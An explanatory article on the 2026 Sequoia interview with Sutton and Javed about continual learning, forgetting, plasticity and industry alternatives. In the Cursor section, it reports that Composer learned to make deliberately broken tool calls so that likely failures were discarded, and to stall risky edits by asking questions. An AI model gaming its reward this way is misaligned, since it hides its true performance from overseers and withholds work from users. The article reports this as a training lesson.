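# Sutton and Javed on why AI models stop learning, in their August 2026 Sequoia interview

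## The interview and the ideas needed to follow it

Continual learning is learning that goes on for as long as a system runs. Most AI models in use today do not do it. Companies train them for months and then release them in a fixed form. On 18 August 2026, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed argued on Training Data, a podcast of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, that such models are incomplete and that the obstacle to better ones is a shortage of good algorithms. Two Sequoia partners, Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin, interviewed them. The firm published the full transcript as *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

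Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Andrew Barto for founding modern reinforcement learning, a method of learning by trial and error. In his much-quoted 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that AI researchers do better with methods that improve as computers get faster than by trying to build in human knowledge. Javed did his doctorate with Sutton at the University of Alberta and is now his business partner.

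Sutton and Javed's company, Oak Lab, was five weeks old when the episode came out. On 13 July both men had announced that they were leaving Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI firm, to found the lab, which The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* places in Toronto. Sutton had no quarrel with Keen. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes him describing "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence" and, in the same post, calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, the founders state on the lab's website that their algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, and they hope one day to run a very large agent on 20 watts. The lab shares its name with a design Sutton had already sketched in *The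 Oak Architecture*, a talk for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. In that design, every component of the agent learns continually and every weight has its own learned step size (both terms come up below).

Sequoia was not a neutral host. During the interview, Sutton told Huang and Lin, "I talked to you guys about investing today". In November Javed announced a funding round for Oak Lab, led jointly by Sequoia, Radical Ventures and Amplify Partners, as Cole reported in *Richard Sutton's Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital* (2026). The investors have not disclosed the amount. Sequoia also backs Ineffable Intelligence, a London lab run by David Silver, a former student of Sutton's. Huang and Lin announced in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that Sequoia would co-lead the lab's first round, and Lightspeed, the other lead investor, dated its own announcement,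 *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026), 27 April. Silver plans to use no human data at all, which is further than Sutton and Javed go.

However, Lin's past investments include OpenAI, according to Sourcery's *Alfred Lin & Pat Grady to Lead Sequoia*, so the firm stands to gain whichever side turns out to be right. The hosts also argued during the interview, and Huang in particular returned several times to simulation and the uses of context. They questioned the remedies less closely. When Sutton called one of the main obstacles "totally curable", they asked what the cure was but not how well it had worked.

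### Weights, and how they change

A neural network is a long piece of arithmetic with adjustable numbers in it. The numbers are its weights, and they hold whatever the network has learned. A toy case is enough to show how they change. Suppose a delivery firm wants to predict how many minutes a bicycle trip will take from two inputs, the distance in kilometres and whether it is raining (1 for yes, 0 for no):

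predicted minutes = (distance weight × kilometres) + (rain weight × rain)

Suppose the distance weight is 4 and the rain weight is 5. The network then predicts trip times using only the rule "four minutes per kilometre, plus five if it's wet". For a wet 3 km trip, it predicts 17 minutes. The trip takes 20, so the prediction is 3 minutes too short.

To learn from this error, the network multiplies it by each weight's input and by a small number called the step size (or learning rate), then adds the result to that weight. The step size sets how much the weights change on each update. With a step size of 0.1, the distance weight rises by 0.1 × 3 × 3 = 0.9 and the rain weight by 0.1 × 3 × 1 = 0.3. The prediction for that trip is now exactly 20. A smaller step size would have left the prediction too low, and a larger one would have made it too high.

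However, the update from one rainy evening made the network worse at predicting dry trips. Before the update, it correctly predicted 12 minutes for a dry trip of 3 km. Now it predicts 14.7 minutes, because wet and dry trips share the distance weight, which the update changed.

The usual protection is the batch, a group of examples whose errors the training program averages before it changes any weight. If the batch contains the wet trip and nine dry trips of the same length, each of which took 12 minutes, the first update barely disturbs the dry prediction but also barely improves the wet one. If the program trains on the same ten trips a few hundred times, the dry trips keep bringing the distance weight back to 4 while the rain weight rises towards 8, and the network ends up predicting both kinds of trip correctly.

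| | Distance weight | Rain weight | Dry 3 km trip (true time 12) | Wet 3 km trip (true time 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| One update on the wet trip alone | 4.9 | 5.3 | 14.7 | 20 |
| One update on the batch of ten | 4.09 | 5.03 | 12.27 | 17.3 |
| Several hundred updates on that batch | about 4 | about 8 | about 12 | about 20 |

A learner can only go over old trips again if it keeps them. A replay buffer stores past experience so that a learner can train on it repeatedly. Oak Lab proposes to do without one. The alternative is streaming learning, in which the system learns from each moment of experience as it arrives and then discards it. In the toy case, a streaming learner faces the second row of the table every time it rains.

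Useful networks have many more parts, with layers of units between the input and the output. Each unit computes some feature of the input. It multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total. One common function passes on the total if it is positive and gives zero otherwise. Given the hour and the day of the week as inputs, one unit in the delivery network might come to respond to rush-hour traffic. No one specifies what that unit's output should be, so the program needs a way to work out how much each weight inside the network contributed to the final error. The standard method, backpropagation, starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers, computing for each weight how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. According to the textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, backpropagation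 drives learning in language models and in essentially every other powerful modern network. Sutton and Javed want to keep backpropagation and add to it.

### From training to release

A language model is a network of this kind with billions of weights or more. It takes text as input and outputs a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. In the first stage, pretraining, engineers run the model over an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet, in large batches, and each update makes the word that came next a little more probable. The resulting model predicts text well but is a poor assistant. In post-training, engineers adjust the same weights using much smaller and more selective material: example answers, human or automated ratings of the model's own answers, and mathematics or programming problems whose solutions a computer can check.

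Then the company releases the model, and its weights stop changing, no matter how many conversations it has. Such a model is called frozen. Javed objects that the model no longer learns while people are using it. He accepts the training that comes before release. "We can do as much pre-training as we want," he told Lin, and he had no objection to post-training either.

A frozen model can still behave differently from one conversation to the next because its answers also depend on its context, which is the text or other input available to it while it answers. Suppose the delivery firm asks a language model for a trip time and adds a note that the bridge has been shut since Monday. The estimate goes up, but the weights haven't changed, and if the next conversation lacks the note, the old estimate comes back. Assistants that "remember" their users mostly work by saving such notes and adding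 them to the context later. Huang pointed out that the assistants store memories about her and learn in context, and Sutton answered that "their weights never change". Both were right about the facts, but they disagree about whether stored memories and learning in context can substitute for changing the weights.

Not every product's model stays fixed after release. Huang brought up Tab, the autocomplete model in the code editor Cursor, and Javed agreed that it counts as continual learning because its weights change with use. As he understood it, the company collects data from thousands or millions of users and makes a single update from the whole batch, so a programmer who wants to teach the model an unusual habit has to compete with everyone else's data.

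Both guests made their careers in reinforcement learning, which uses a different kind of feedback from the examples so far. In the delivery example, the program received the true answer after each trip. In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program or a robot) acts and gets back only a reward, a number that scores how things went. It adjusts its weights to collect more reward over the long run, which can mean accepting a poor result now to get better ones later. If the firm's program chose the cyclists' routes, it would get the time for its chosen route but not for the others, so it would sometimes have to try a route it predicted would be slower. The best-known success is AlphaGo, the program from Silver's team at DeepMind that played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, without human games, and by Huang and Lin's figures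 its rating rose from about 3,700 to over 5,000 on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their results. Language-model companies already use reinforcement learning in post-training. Sutton and Javed want the learning to continue once the product is in use.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Simply leaving a model's learning switched on can cause two separate problems, which a listener could easily mistake for one in the interview.

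Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier knowledge when a network trains on something new. This happened in the toy network when training on a wet trip ruined the dry prediction. Javed described the same effect in full-size models, where updating the whole model on one sample damages its previous knowledge. Researchers measure forgetting by training a network on new material and then testing it again on the old.

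Loss of plasticity is the decline of a network's ability to learn new things after long training. It can happen even when the network's old knowledge is intact. For example, the rush-hour unit gives zero whenever its total is negative. If long training moves its weights to values where the total is negative for every trip the firm makes, the unit always gives zero. Changing any of its weights slightly would then make no difference to the error, so backpropagation computes a change of zero for all of them and the unit stays as it is. A network with many such units has little left to build new features from when, say, the firm switches to electric bicycles. Dead units like this are only one cause of loss of plasticity. To test for it, researchers give the long-trained network a new task and compare its progress with that of a fresh network starting from random weights.

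A network can have either problem without the other. One that learns each new task quickly but overwrites the last is fully plastic and forgets everything. A frozen model keeps what it has learned but can't learn anything new. Reducing one problem can also worsen the other, since the crudest way to protect old weights is to make every step size tiny, which stops the network from learning anything new.

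In the interview Sutton raised the problem of catastrophic forgetting, and Huang and Lin asked him how to cure it. He gave two remedies. The first, step-size optimization, addresses forgetting by learning a separate step size for each weight along with the weights themselves, so that most weights hardly change when a new example arrives. The second, generate and test, proposes new units at random, keeps those that prove useful and replaces the rest. His example was continual backprop, which is backpropagation with a few new random units added as it runs. He described loss of plasticity, without using the term, when he explained that ordinary backpropagation has random weights only at the start and that over time "all that variety from the randomness gets used up".

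Adding fresh units gives a network room to learn, but it does not by itself stop the next rainy evening from changing the distance weight. An experiment in which new units keep a network learning is therefore not yet evidence that the network retains what it has learned. Because both remedies came in reply to one question about forgetting, a listener could take them for parts of a single solution. Sequoia Capital comes close to doing this in its summary of the episode, where it credits the ideas behind continual backprop with making catastrophic forgetting curable.

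### Where the two sides part

Sutton and Javed think that a system with fixed weights has stopped learning, however well it uses its context, and that the world will always contain more than any training run could cover. Huang asked whether the obstacle might be deployment, infrastructure and data privacy, since anyone can already update weights from user interactions. Javed replied that it was "absolutely an algorithmic gap".

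Huang outlined the opposing view in a question. On this view, the current split may be right, with skills that everybody needs going into the weights and whatever is specific to one person going into the context. Someone who holds this view can agree with Javed about what naive updating does to a model and conclude that it makes sense to freeze the model, then replace it with a retrained version when it is out of date.

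Part of the dispute is whether context and periodic retraining leave out anything that only a change of weights can supply, and whether simulated experience before release could fill that gap. The other part is whether the proposed methods would work. Separate step sizes would have to prevent forgetting, and new units would have to preserve plasticity, in networks far larger than toy ones. Oak Lab wants to achieve both from a single stream of experience, without storing data. Even if all of this worked, a company would still need a way to vouch for a model that has changed since it was tested.

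## Sutton and Javed's case that a mind must keep learning

Sutton does not think his position is a daring one. "All learning is continual," he told Huang and Lin, and until recently nobody would have needed a special phrase for it. He and Javed made their argument in pieces over the course of the interview. Put in order, it has four premises:

1. The world is far more complex than any agent in it (the big world hypothesis). Sutton finds this obvious because the world contains other agents. Javed added that the two largest AI systems in existence could never fully model each other, since each would be as complex as the other.
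2. An agent's knowledge is therefore always an approximation, and a severe one. The agent has to fit it to the part of the world it is in, and fit it again when it meets a different part.
3. Fitting it again means changing the weights. New context helps, but it is not enough.
4. AI companies stop changing a model's weights when they release it.

If all four are true, a released model cannot do something that any mind in a large world has to do.

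Most of the dispute is about premise 3. Javed supports it by arguing that context changes a model's input but not how the model processes it. A model that learned in training how a shut bridge affects a journey can use a note about the bridge, but it learns nothing from the note about how journeys work. When Huang asked whether changing a few weights would be enough, Sutton did not say. He pointed to all the new concepts that the language model formed in training. Those came from changing weights, and he wants that process to continue.

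Sutton had made the same point a year earlier in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a language model makes no adjustment when something unexpected happens. Patel disagreed, saying that a model working on a math problem will sometimes write that its approach was wrong and start again with another. Patel was right that this is an adjustment, but it lasts only as long as the context does.

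The first two premises also leave open how often an agent has to refit its knowledge. A company that retrains its model every few months also refits the model's knowledge, but slowly and for everyone at once. To show that this isn't enough, Sutton and Javed need cases where it would be too slow or too general.

### What they concede

Sutton and Javed disagree with the rest of the field on fewer points than Sutton's tone suggests. Javed accepts pretraining and post-training, and he agrees that some information can stay in the context as long as the weights can change too. Sutton said there was "nothing wrong with prior knowledge" and that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". He expects people to copy intelligent robots, including their knowledge, and let each copy keep learning.

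He also praised language models as "an amazing scientific breakthrough", because language had been the last stronghold of symbolic methods, which work by explicit rules. But he complained that people treat them as the whole of AI when they are "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He gave no basis for the figure, which is best read as meaning an important part.

This is a softer position than he took with Patel, who had suggested that an agent could start from a language model and then learn from experience. Sutton rejected the idea. He said that training on text gives a model no goal, so there is no right or wrong answer, and without a right answer nothing can count as prior knowledge. He said that one could always start from human knowledge in principle, but in practice "it has always turned out to be bad".

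Sutton went beyond his premises in the Sequoia interview when he doubted that anyone could get PhD-level expertise out of a system that no longer learns. The premises imply only that an approximation will go out of date later, and until then it can be good enough for expert work.

### Learning to walk by sight

Javed's main example of how a mind adapts was the loss of proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are without looking. People who lose it cannot walk at first, he said, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. When something that has been true for 20 years stops being true, he said, the brain can "update that and get rid of that".

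The description fits Ian Waterman, who lost touch and proprioception below the neck at 19, after a viral infection. The nerves that drive his muscles still worked. According to The Conversation's *Proprioception, our imperceptible 6th sense*, he spent 17 months in a rehabilitation centre learning to sit, feed himself, dress, stand and walk by watching the moving part and thinking through the action. According to an American Psychological Association article, the whole process took three years of trial and error, so Javed has the timescale about right.

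However, Waterman is the exception. In *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements*, Miall, Kitchen and colleagues (2018) studied him and two women with similar nerve damage. Neither woman ever walked unaided again, although one had normal muscle strength. Waterman walked unaided for many years, but by the time of the study he used a wheelchair for anything beyond a few metres.

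Waterman did not get back what he had lost. Jonathan Cole, a neurophysiologist who has worked with him for over 30 years, writes in Oxford University Press' *Movement without touch* (2016) that a head cold or a power cut still takes him "back to stage one", because he cannot control his body without attention and light. Miall, Afanasyeva and colleagues (2021), in *The role of somatosensation in automatic visuo-motor control*, describe his movements as having "little or no automaticity". They compared him with a woman who has had neither touch nor proprioception since birth. Both drew and wrote while repeating an audiobook aloud, to test how much attention their movements needed. According to the University of Birmingham's summary, she also relies on sight, but far less consciously. The comparison involves only two people, but it suggests that a brain that develops without these senses can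 use sight to guide movement with less conscious attention, which Waterman's has not managed in more than 40 years of practice.

Waterman resembles a frozen model with a good set of notes in that he has to keep everything in view and in mind, and he loses the skill when he can't. But a frozen model would have been no better at walking in the seventeenth month than in the first, whereas Waterman's brain changed and stayed changed. In the 2018 experiments, the two women who never walked again also learned. A robot arm pushed each patient's hand sideways during reaches for a target, and all three patients used a cursor showing the hand's position to correct their aim from one reach to the next. So adult brains keep learning after a loss like this, as Javed says, but they don't seem able to discard a foundation laid down over 20 years and build an equally good one.

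### Muscles, school and mathematics

Sutton argued that no animal learns by supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right output, because nobody can show an animal how to twitch its muscles. A teacher can say that the capital of France is Paris, but the pupil has to find out alone which movements of the tongue and throat produce the word. Javed added that copying Sutton's exact movements wouldn't help him, because they would make a different sound in his own mouth.

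Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had already answered a version of this in October 2025. TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025) reports his argument that a zebra that runs within minutes of birth cannot have learned how by twitching at random, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) summarises Karpathy as also saying that animals use learning by reward for things like motor skills but not for tasks that need intelligence. Mowshowitz himself thinks that people use it for both.

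Sutton could accept the zebra example, since inherited skill is a kind of prior knowledge. The bigger difficulty is that his own example is about the kind of feedback a learner gets, while the dispute is about when learning stops. AlphaGo Zero found its moves without anyone showing it the right ones, and its makers could still freeze its weights afterwards. A language model, by contrast, produces text, so people can show it the right output in that form.

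Huang objected that "all of school is supervised learning". Sutton disagreed, and added that school is a tiny fraction of what people learn and that squirrels manage without it. Huang replied that squirrels can't prove mathematical theorems, and that anyone who wants to learn how goes to school. Sutton answered with Moravec's paradox, the observation that feats people find impressive, such as chess, are easy for computers, while seeing and moving are hard. He said computers can already do mathematics because the rules are known in advance, so a proof checker such as Lean can give a program the exact state of a proof after each step, but in most of life the agent has to learn what its actions lead to.

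Lin then argued Huang's side, saying that a child at school gets 10,000 years of accumulated knowledge much faster than experience could provide, and that nobody learns to launch a rocket by launching rockets. Sutton agreed at once that an agent has to be able to imagine and plan. Javed said he would want an AI system to learn from human culture too, as part of its experience. But he was more interested in people who overturn what their culture taught them. They form new abstractions from their own experience and then plan with them, a skill he called "totally missing" from current systems.

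The hosts had the stronger case on what makes humans unusual. Patel had pressed Sutton on the same subject, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could reason out how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy the last. Sutton accepted this but called it "a small thing on top" of trial and error. Copying is a large part of what people want AI systems for, even if it may be small compared with everything a brain does.

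Even so, school doesn't support the case for frozen models. A pupil's brain changes during lessons and keeps changing afterwards, and a mathematician who learned nothing after graduation would make little progress. Huang and Lin showed that much learning comes from other people, which is compatible with all four premises.

### One user, one copy

Javed's other example is a model like Cursor's. He doesn't "want to fight with 100,000 other people" to teach it one unusual habit, and would rather have his own copy to teach.

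The delivery firm's network, for example, predicts 12 minutes for a dry 3 km trip, but one courier rides a heavy cargo bike and takes 18. If her trip goes into a batch with 99 ordinary trips that the network predicted correctly, the update raises the prediction only to about 12.05 minutes. If she has her own copy of the network, the same trip and step size of 0.1 raise it to 17.4.

An opponent would say that the user doesn't need her own copy. The firm could give the network a third input for whether the bike is a cargo bike, or add a note if it uses a language model. That works for anything the user can put into words and the model already understands. Javed's argument is strongest for knowledge that people can't easily write down, such as an editor's sense of when a sentence is finished, but he gave no example of this kind and described no test in which updating a model's weights worked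 better than giving it notes.

The private copy also has a problem. After one trip on the cargo bike, it predicts 17.4 minutes for an ordinary bike as well, which is 5.4 minutes too long. Data from the ninety-nine other couriers would have prevented this error, but her copy no longer learns from them.

### The algorithm they say is missing

This is why Javed calls the gap algorithmic. Cursor can average over its many users, but he said most applications have only "a single stream of data". Without a better algorithm, better infrastructure would only deliver the harmful updates faster.

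Asked whether the new algorithms could rescue today's language models, Javed said "absolutely", but added that nobody could simply start updating an existing model with them. The algorithms meta-learn, meaning that while a network learns about the world, they also learn how it should learn in future, for instance how large each weight's step size should be. An existing model has the knowledge but has never had the second kind of training, so someone would have to train a new foundation model (the large general model on which products are built) from scratch. Javed accepts that a company may do as much pretraining as it likes, but it would have to do that pretraining again in a different way.

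Javed said that many researchers had already explored meta-learning between 2016 and 2018, but that they prepared a learner for one family of problems at a time. Oak Lab wants a method that works on whatever a single stream of experience contains.

### The Alberta Plan

Sutton has had this algorithm on his agenda for years. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) sets out a five-to-ten-year plan with twelve steps towards an agent that learns throughout a long life. Steps 1 and 2 deal with the features a network computes. Steps 3 to 6 apply the results to predicting events and choosing actions. Steps 7 to 11 add a learned model of the world and planning, ending with the Oak architecture. Step 12 uses such an agent to make another agent, possibly a person, more capable.

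In the interview, Sutton described the second step as "continual deep learning" and said it was almost the most important "because it unlocks everything else". An agent that could keep training a deep network could keep updating the model of the world it uses to plan. Without updates, for example, a route planner would keep sending couriers over a bridge that had closed since its model was trained.

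In the 2022 document, Step 2 is instead titled "Supervised feature finding", and the task is to make new features out of existing ones and decide which to discard, because a network has room for only a limited number. Continual learning with a separate step size for each weight belongs to Step 1, where the network has no inner layers. Its update rule is essentially the one from the delivery example, except that each weight has its own learned step size and the inputs are rescaled. Sutton's current "step two" is therefore closer to Steps 1 and 2 combined, which together match the two remedies he gave for catastrophic forgetting. Sutton and his colleagues also didn't single out Step 2 as the key in 2022. They called the first six steps a foundation for the rest and said that useful research could start at any step.

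Both early steps use supervised learning, which Sutton says no animal does. This fits the plan's strategy of solving each problem in the simplest setting where it arises, and Step 3 moves on to a stream of experience. The plan is harder to reconcile with Javed's relaxed view of pretraining. One of its principles is temporal uniformity, meaning that the agent runs the same algorithms at every moment of its life, with no special training periods, which would rule out pretraining. Sutton and colleagues did allow that breaking this rule might sometimes be better, so the two positions are compatible, though the plan is stricter.

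The later steps concern abstraction. In the version Sutton presented at NeurIPS, the agent builds a feature, sets itself the subtask of making that feature active, and learns a way to do it (an "option"). It then learns a model of the option's results and plans with that model. A courier's agent might have a feature that is active at the river crossing. It would learn how to get to the crossing and how long that takes, and could then plan a route in a few large steps instead of thousands of small ones.

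Sutton told Huang and Lin that there were "no instances" in the field of learning a model and then planning with it. Taken literally, this is wrong, because Sutton's own Dyna, which the Alberta Plan cites as past work, does both. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the agent has discovered for itself. Sutton thinks continual deep learning is the step that unlocks the others in the plan. Four years into the plan, it was not yet working, but he hopes it will be "in the next couple years".

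### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton is confident that it will come partly because of how he reads AI's history. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped at first and then stopped helping. Later, a more general method that could use far more computation, through search or learning, overtook those programs. For example, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding how people play. Sutton wrote that human knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other, but in practice they tend to", because time spent on one is taken from the other.

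Sutton counts language models as both a positive and a negative example of the pattern. A simple method, predicting the next word, could absorb the whole internet and kept improving as companies added computation, but it absorbs human knowledge, which is finite. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, as search overtook the chess experts. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates a "hard" reading of the essay, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, that methods relying on computation have historically beaten those relying on human knowledge. Language models look like a triumph on the hard reading but are a puzzle on the soft one, because they rely heavily on both computation and human knowledge.

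In July 2026 Sutton went further, telling the World AI Conference that learning from human data had reached its limit, with many of the good sources used up, according to the Chinese journalist 金 (2026) in *强化学习之父* ("The father of reinforcement learning"). This is an argument against relying on pretraining alone. It is weaker against the reinforcement learning in post-training, because the size of the internet doesn't limit how much a model can practise.

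The lesson also has little bearing on whether a model should keep learning after release. A company could train a model entirely on the model's own experience, with as much computation as the company could afford, and then freeze it without contradicting the essay. The history that Sutton tells supports learning from experience over learning from people, but he still needs the four premises to show that learning must continue after release.

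### Why the large labs have not done it

Huang asked why nobody is working on much more efficient learning if it is possible. Sutton joked that using lots of energy is how people at the labs "show they're real men". Javed answered that the field is stuck in a local minimum. In optimization, a local minimum is a solution that any small change would make worse, so a method that accepts only immediate improvements gets stuck there even if a better solution exists. He said that a new kind of algorithm will almost certainly do worse than the current kind before it does better, and that the big labs are too locked into their products to accept that. He also said that the research groups he looks at don't believe it can be done, so they never work through the technical problems.

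Karpathy disagrees with Sutton about animals but partly agrees with him here. According to TBPN Digest, he thinks the field may be relying too much on what it already has and exploring too little.

But a bad idea would also lower performance at first. Javed's account explains why Oak Lab would have no impressive results yet, but it would explain this equally well if the lab were never going to get any. The account also fits small experiments less well than large ones. A lab that couldn't risk its main product on a new algorithm could still use it to train a network a thousandth of the size from scratch, and run it long enough to see whether it catches up.

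## The case for freezing weights and learning by other means

The large labs may also freeze their models because freezing is good engineering. When the delivery firm hears that a bridge has closed, it can add a note in a minute and delete it when the bridge reopens. If it had trained the closure into its network's weights, it would have to train the network again to remove it, and it couldn't be sure what else the two rounds of training had changed. A note about one customer also affects only that customer, while everyone shares weights that the company tested before release.

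Weights also have limited capacity, as Federico Cassano of Cursor and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks point out in an interview with Sequoia Capital. The two worked together on Cursor's coding model, Composer, and devoted all of its capacity to software engineering, which they say made it better at the job and cheaper to run. Shared weights are a poor place to store one user's preferences, or facts that will be different next week.

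These are reasons for the split Huang described, with shared skills in the weights and personal details in the context. When the notes don't all fit in the context, a search program adds only the relevant ones, which engineers call retrieval. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert takes this argument furthest. He argues on his blog, Interconnects, that models' inability to learn continually doesn't matter for the path AI is on, because scaling up present systems will produce "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". Whether he is right depends on how much a model can learn while its weights stay the same.

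### How a model learns from its context

Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of network that reads text in tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, each layer computes and stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the layer processes a later token, it computes a third list, the query, and compares it with all the stored keys. It then adds up the stored values, counting each more heavily the better its key matches the query. This operation, called attention, allows earlier text, such as a note about a bridge, to change an answer three pages later.

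Attention can do the same arithmetic as a weight update. The delivery network predicted 17 minutes for a wet 3 km trip that took 20. One update with a step size of 0.1 changes its prediction for any other trip by this amount:

change = step size × error × (old km × new km + old rain × new rain)

For a dry 3 km trip, the change is 0.1 × 3 × (3 × 3 + 1 × 0) = 2.7 minutes, which raised that prediction from 12 to 14.7. A program could instead leave the weights alone, keep the wet trip in memory, and compute the same 2.7 minutes whenever someone asks about a dry 3 km trip. The wet trip's inputs then serve as the key, the dry trip's inputs as the query, and the error as the value. Von Oswald and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023) that a simplified attention layer can reproduce one step of this kind of learning, and that small transformers trained on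 such problems arrive at much the same method.

Javed is right that context doesn't change the weights, but a model can still learn something from it. What it can learn depends on what training has already put in the weights. As Javed told Lin, the model "has already learned" how to respond when its state changes. Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, points out that this ability emerged by itself because models had to process long sequences in training. He suggests that if information could pass from one context to the next, models could learn to be just as flexible over longer periods.

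Context also takes far more memory than weights to store the same knowledge. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Dan Biderman, a co-founder of the startup Engram, says that the stored keys and values for a single Wikipedia article can fill 80 gigabytes, while the weights of a 70-billion-weight Llama model take about 100 gigabytes and hold a blurry copy of the whole internet. The 80-gigabyte figure looks too high. Llama 3 70B stores about a third of a megabyte per token, so an article of 10,000 tokens would need a little over 3 gigabytes, which is still around 80,000 times the size of the text.

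### Cursor's updates every few hours

Cursor's engineers have described in detail how they update weights after release. Tab, the autocomplete model that came up in the interview, suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain that they train it on whether programmers accept its suggestions. In a simplified version of their scheme, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore gets the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

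The method needs users' reactions to the current version's suggestions, because reactions to an older version's are a poor guide to updating the current one. Cursor therefore has to release each version to users before it can compute the next update, and each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, about 25 to 33 million arrive in that time.

The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If users had been accepting 30 out of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 out of 79. Programmers got about as many useful suggestions as before and fewer useless ones, so the model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion.

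Composer, which writes and edits code, goes through a similar process. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that one round takes about five hours. The team collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and checks the new version for regressions before releasing it. In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3%.

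The team also had to undo some of what the model learned. At first they threw away every example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. The model then learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, since a discarded example couldn't count against it. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written.

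Cursor is thus closer to Sutton and Javed's position than a company that leaves a model unchanged for months. But its engineers' account supports Javed's complaint that one user can't teach a pooled model. Jackson and colleagues write that the reward signal for Composer is noisy and that they need large batches to make any progress, so one programmer's unusual habit will hardly affect the model. They are exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, which would help if the whole firm shares the habit.

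Cursor compared each model only with an earlier version of itself, so its published gains don't show whether a written note about the habit would work better or worse than an update.

### A model for each team

Biderman and his co-founder, Jessy Lin, want each team to have its own weights. Engram works with Notion, Microsoft and the legal AI company Harvey, and it trains models on a team's writing and its conversations with AI agents. It does this mainly with adapters, small sets of weights that engineers add to a finished model. A common type, LoRA, leaves a large table of weights unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin tables. An 8,192 by 8,192 table contains about 67 million weights, while two thin tables of 8,192 by 16 contain about 262,000 in total, or 0.4% as many. Training changes only the thin tables, so removing them restores the original model.

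Jessy Lin's best argument for storing knowledge in weights is that a model could then bring up relevant facts that nobody thought to look up. An employee who hears about a colleague's project may remember a related one and mention it without being asked. Lin says a retrieval system finds only what someone has told it to search for. Biderman adds that models often can't identify where to look. He also expects people to generate tens of millions of tokens a day soon, which would be expensive to search and reread. As an illustration, without citing measurements, he describes a model trained on a team's data that answers a question in 100 tokens, when the best general models would use 100,000.

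However, neither founder wants to get rid of context. Biderman compares it to sticky notes, which he says people should never give up. He calls the question of what to put in the weights "an unsolved problem". A hotel room number from last year is better written down, while the code to your front door is worth memorizing. He admits that constantly changing facts are hard to train into weights, and that it is hard to keep training a model without destroying it.

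Ronak Malde, a co-founder of another startup, Trajectory, thinks current agents only appear to keep learning. He calls this "pseudo continual learning", according to Sequoia Capital's *A Model For Everyone* (2026). The agents are intelligent, but engineers update them in offline batches, and he compares them to a paper road map that can't be redrawn during a trip.

Trajectory's main technical change is to use a variant of GRPO, the usual method for learning from reward, that needs only one attempt at each task. In standard GRPO, a model attempts the same task many times, often 16, and the training program scores each attempt against the group's average. That requires a simulated environment that can be reset, but a customer's real task happens only once. Malde's main example is Harvey, which trained an open model with Trajectory's help and raised the model's score on Harvey's own legal benchmark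 from 4% to 18%, at a sixth of the cost of a leading model. This is good evidence that training on a company's own work can be worthwhile. But 18% is a low score, and an improvement from one round of training doesn't show that the model would keep improving month after month.

Separate weights also cost more to run. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel estimated that a model such as DeepSeek V3 makes full use of its hardware only when generating more than 2,400 sequences at once. The chips have to fetch the weights from memory for each new token, and a single fetch can serve every conversation that uses the same weights. Someone running a fully private copy for one conversation might pay over 100 times as much for computing power. A large company could generate enough traffic for its own copy, but an individual could not. Adapters avoid most of this cost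 because everyone still shares the large tables. They suit the programmer who wants to teach a model one habit, provided that such a small set of weights can hold it.

### Patel's saxophone and Karpathy's ghosts

Patel's view on whether context is enough has shifted. Patel (2025) estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to build small tools with language models for producing his podcast, and complained that it was hard to get humanlike work out of them. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with him that the lack of continual learning was a serious obstacle, while Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei sounded less worried.

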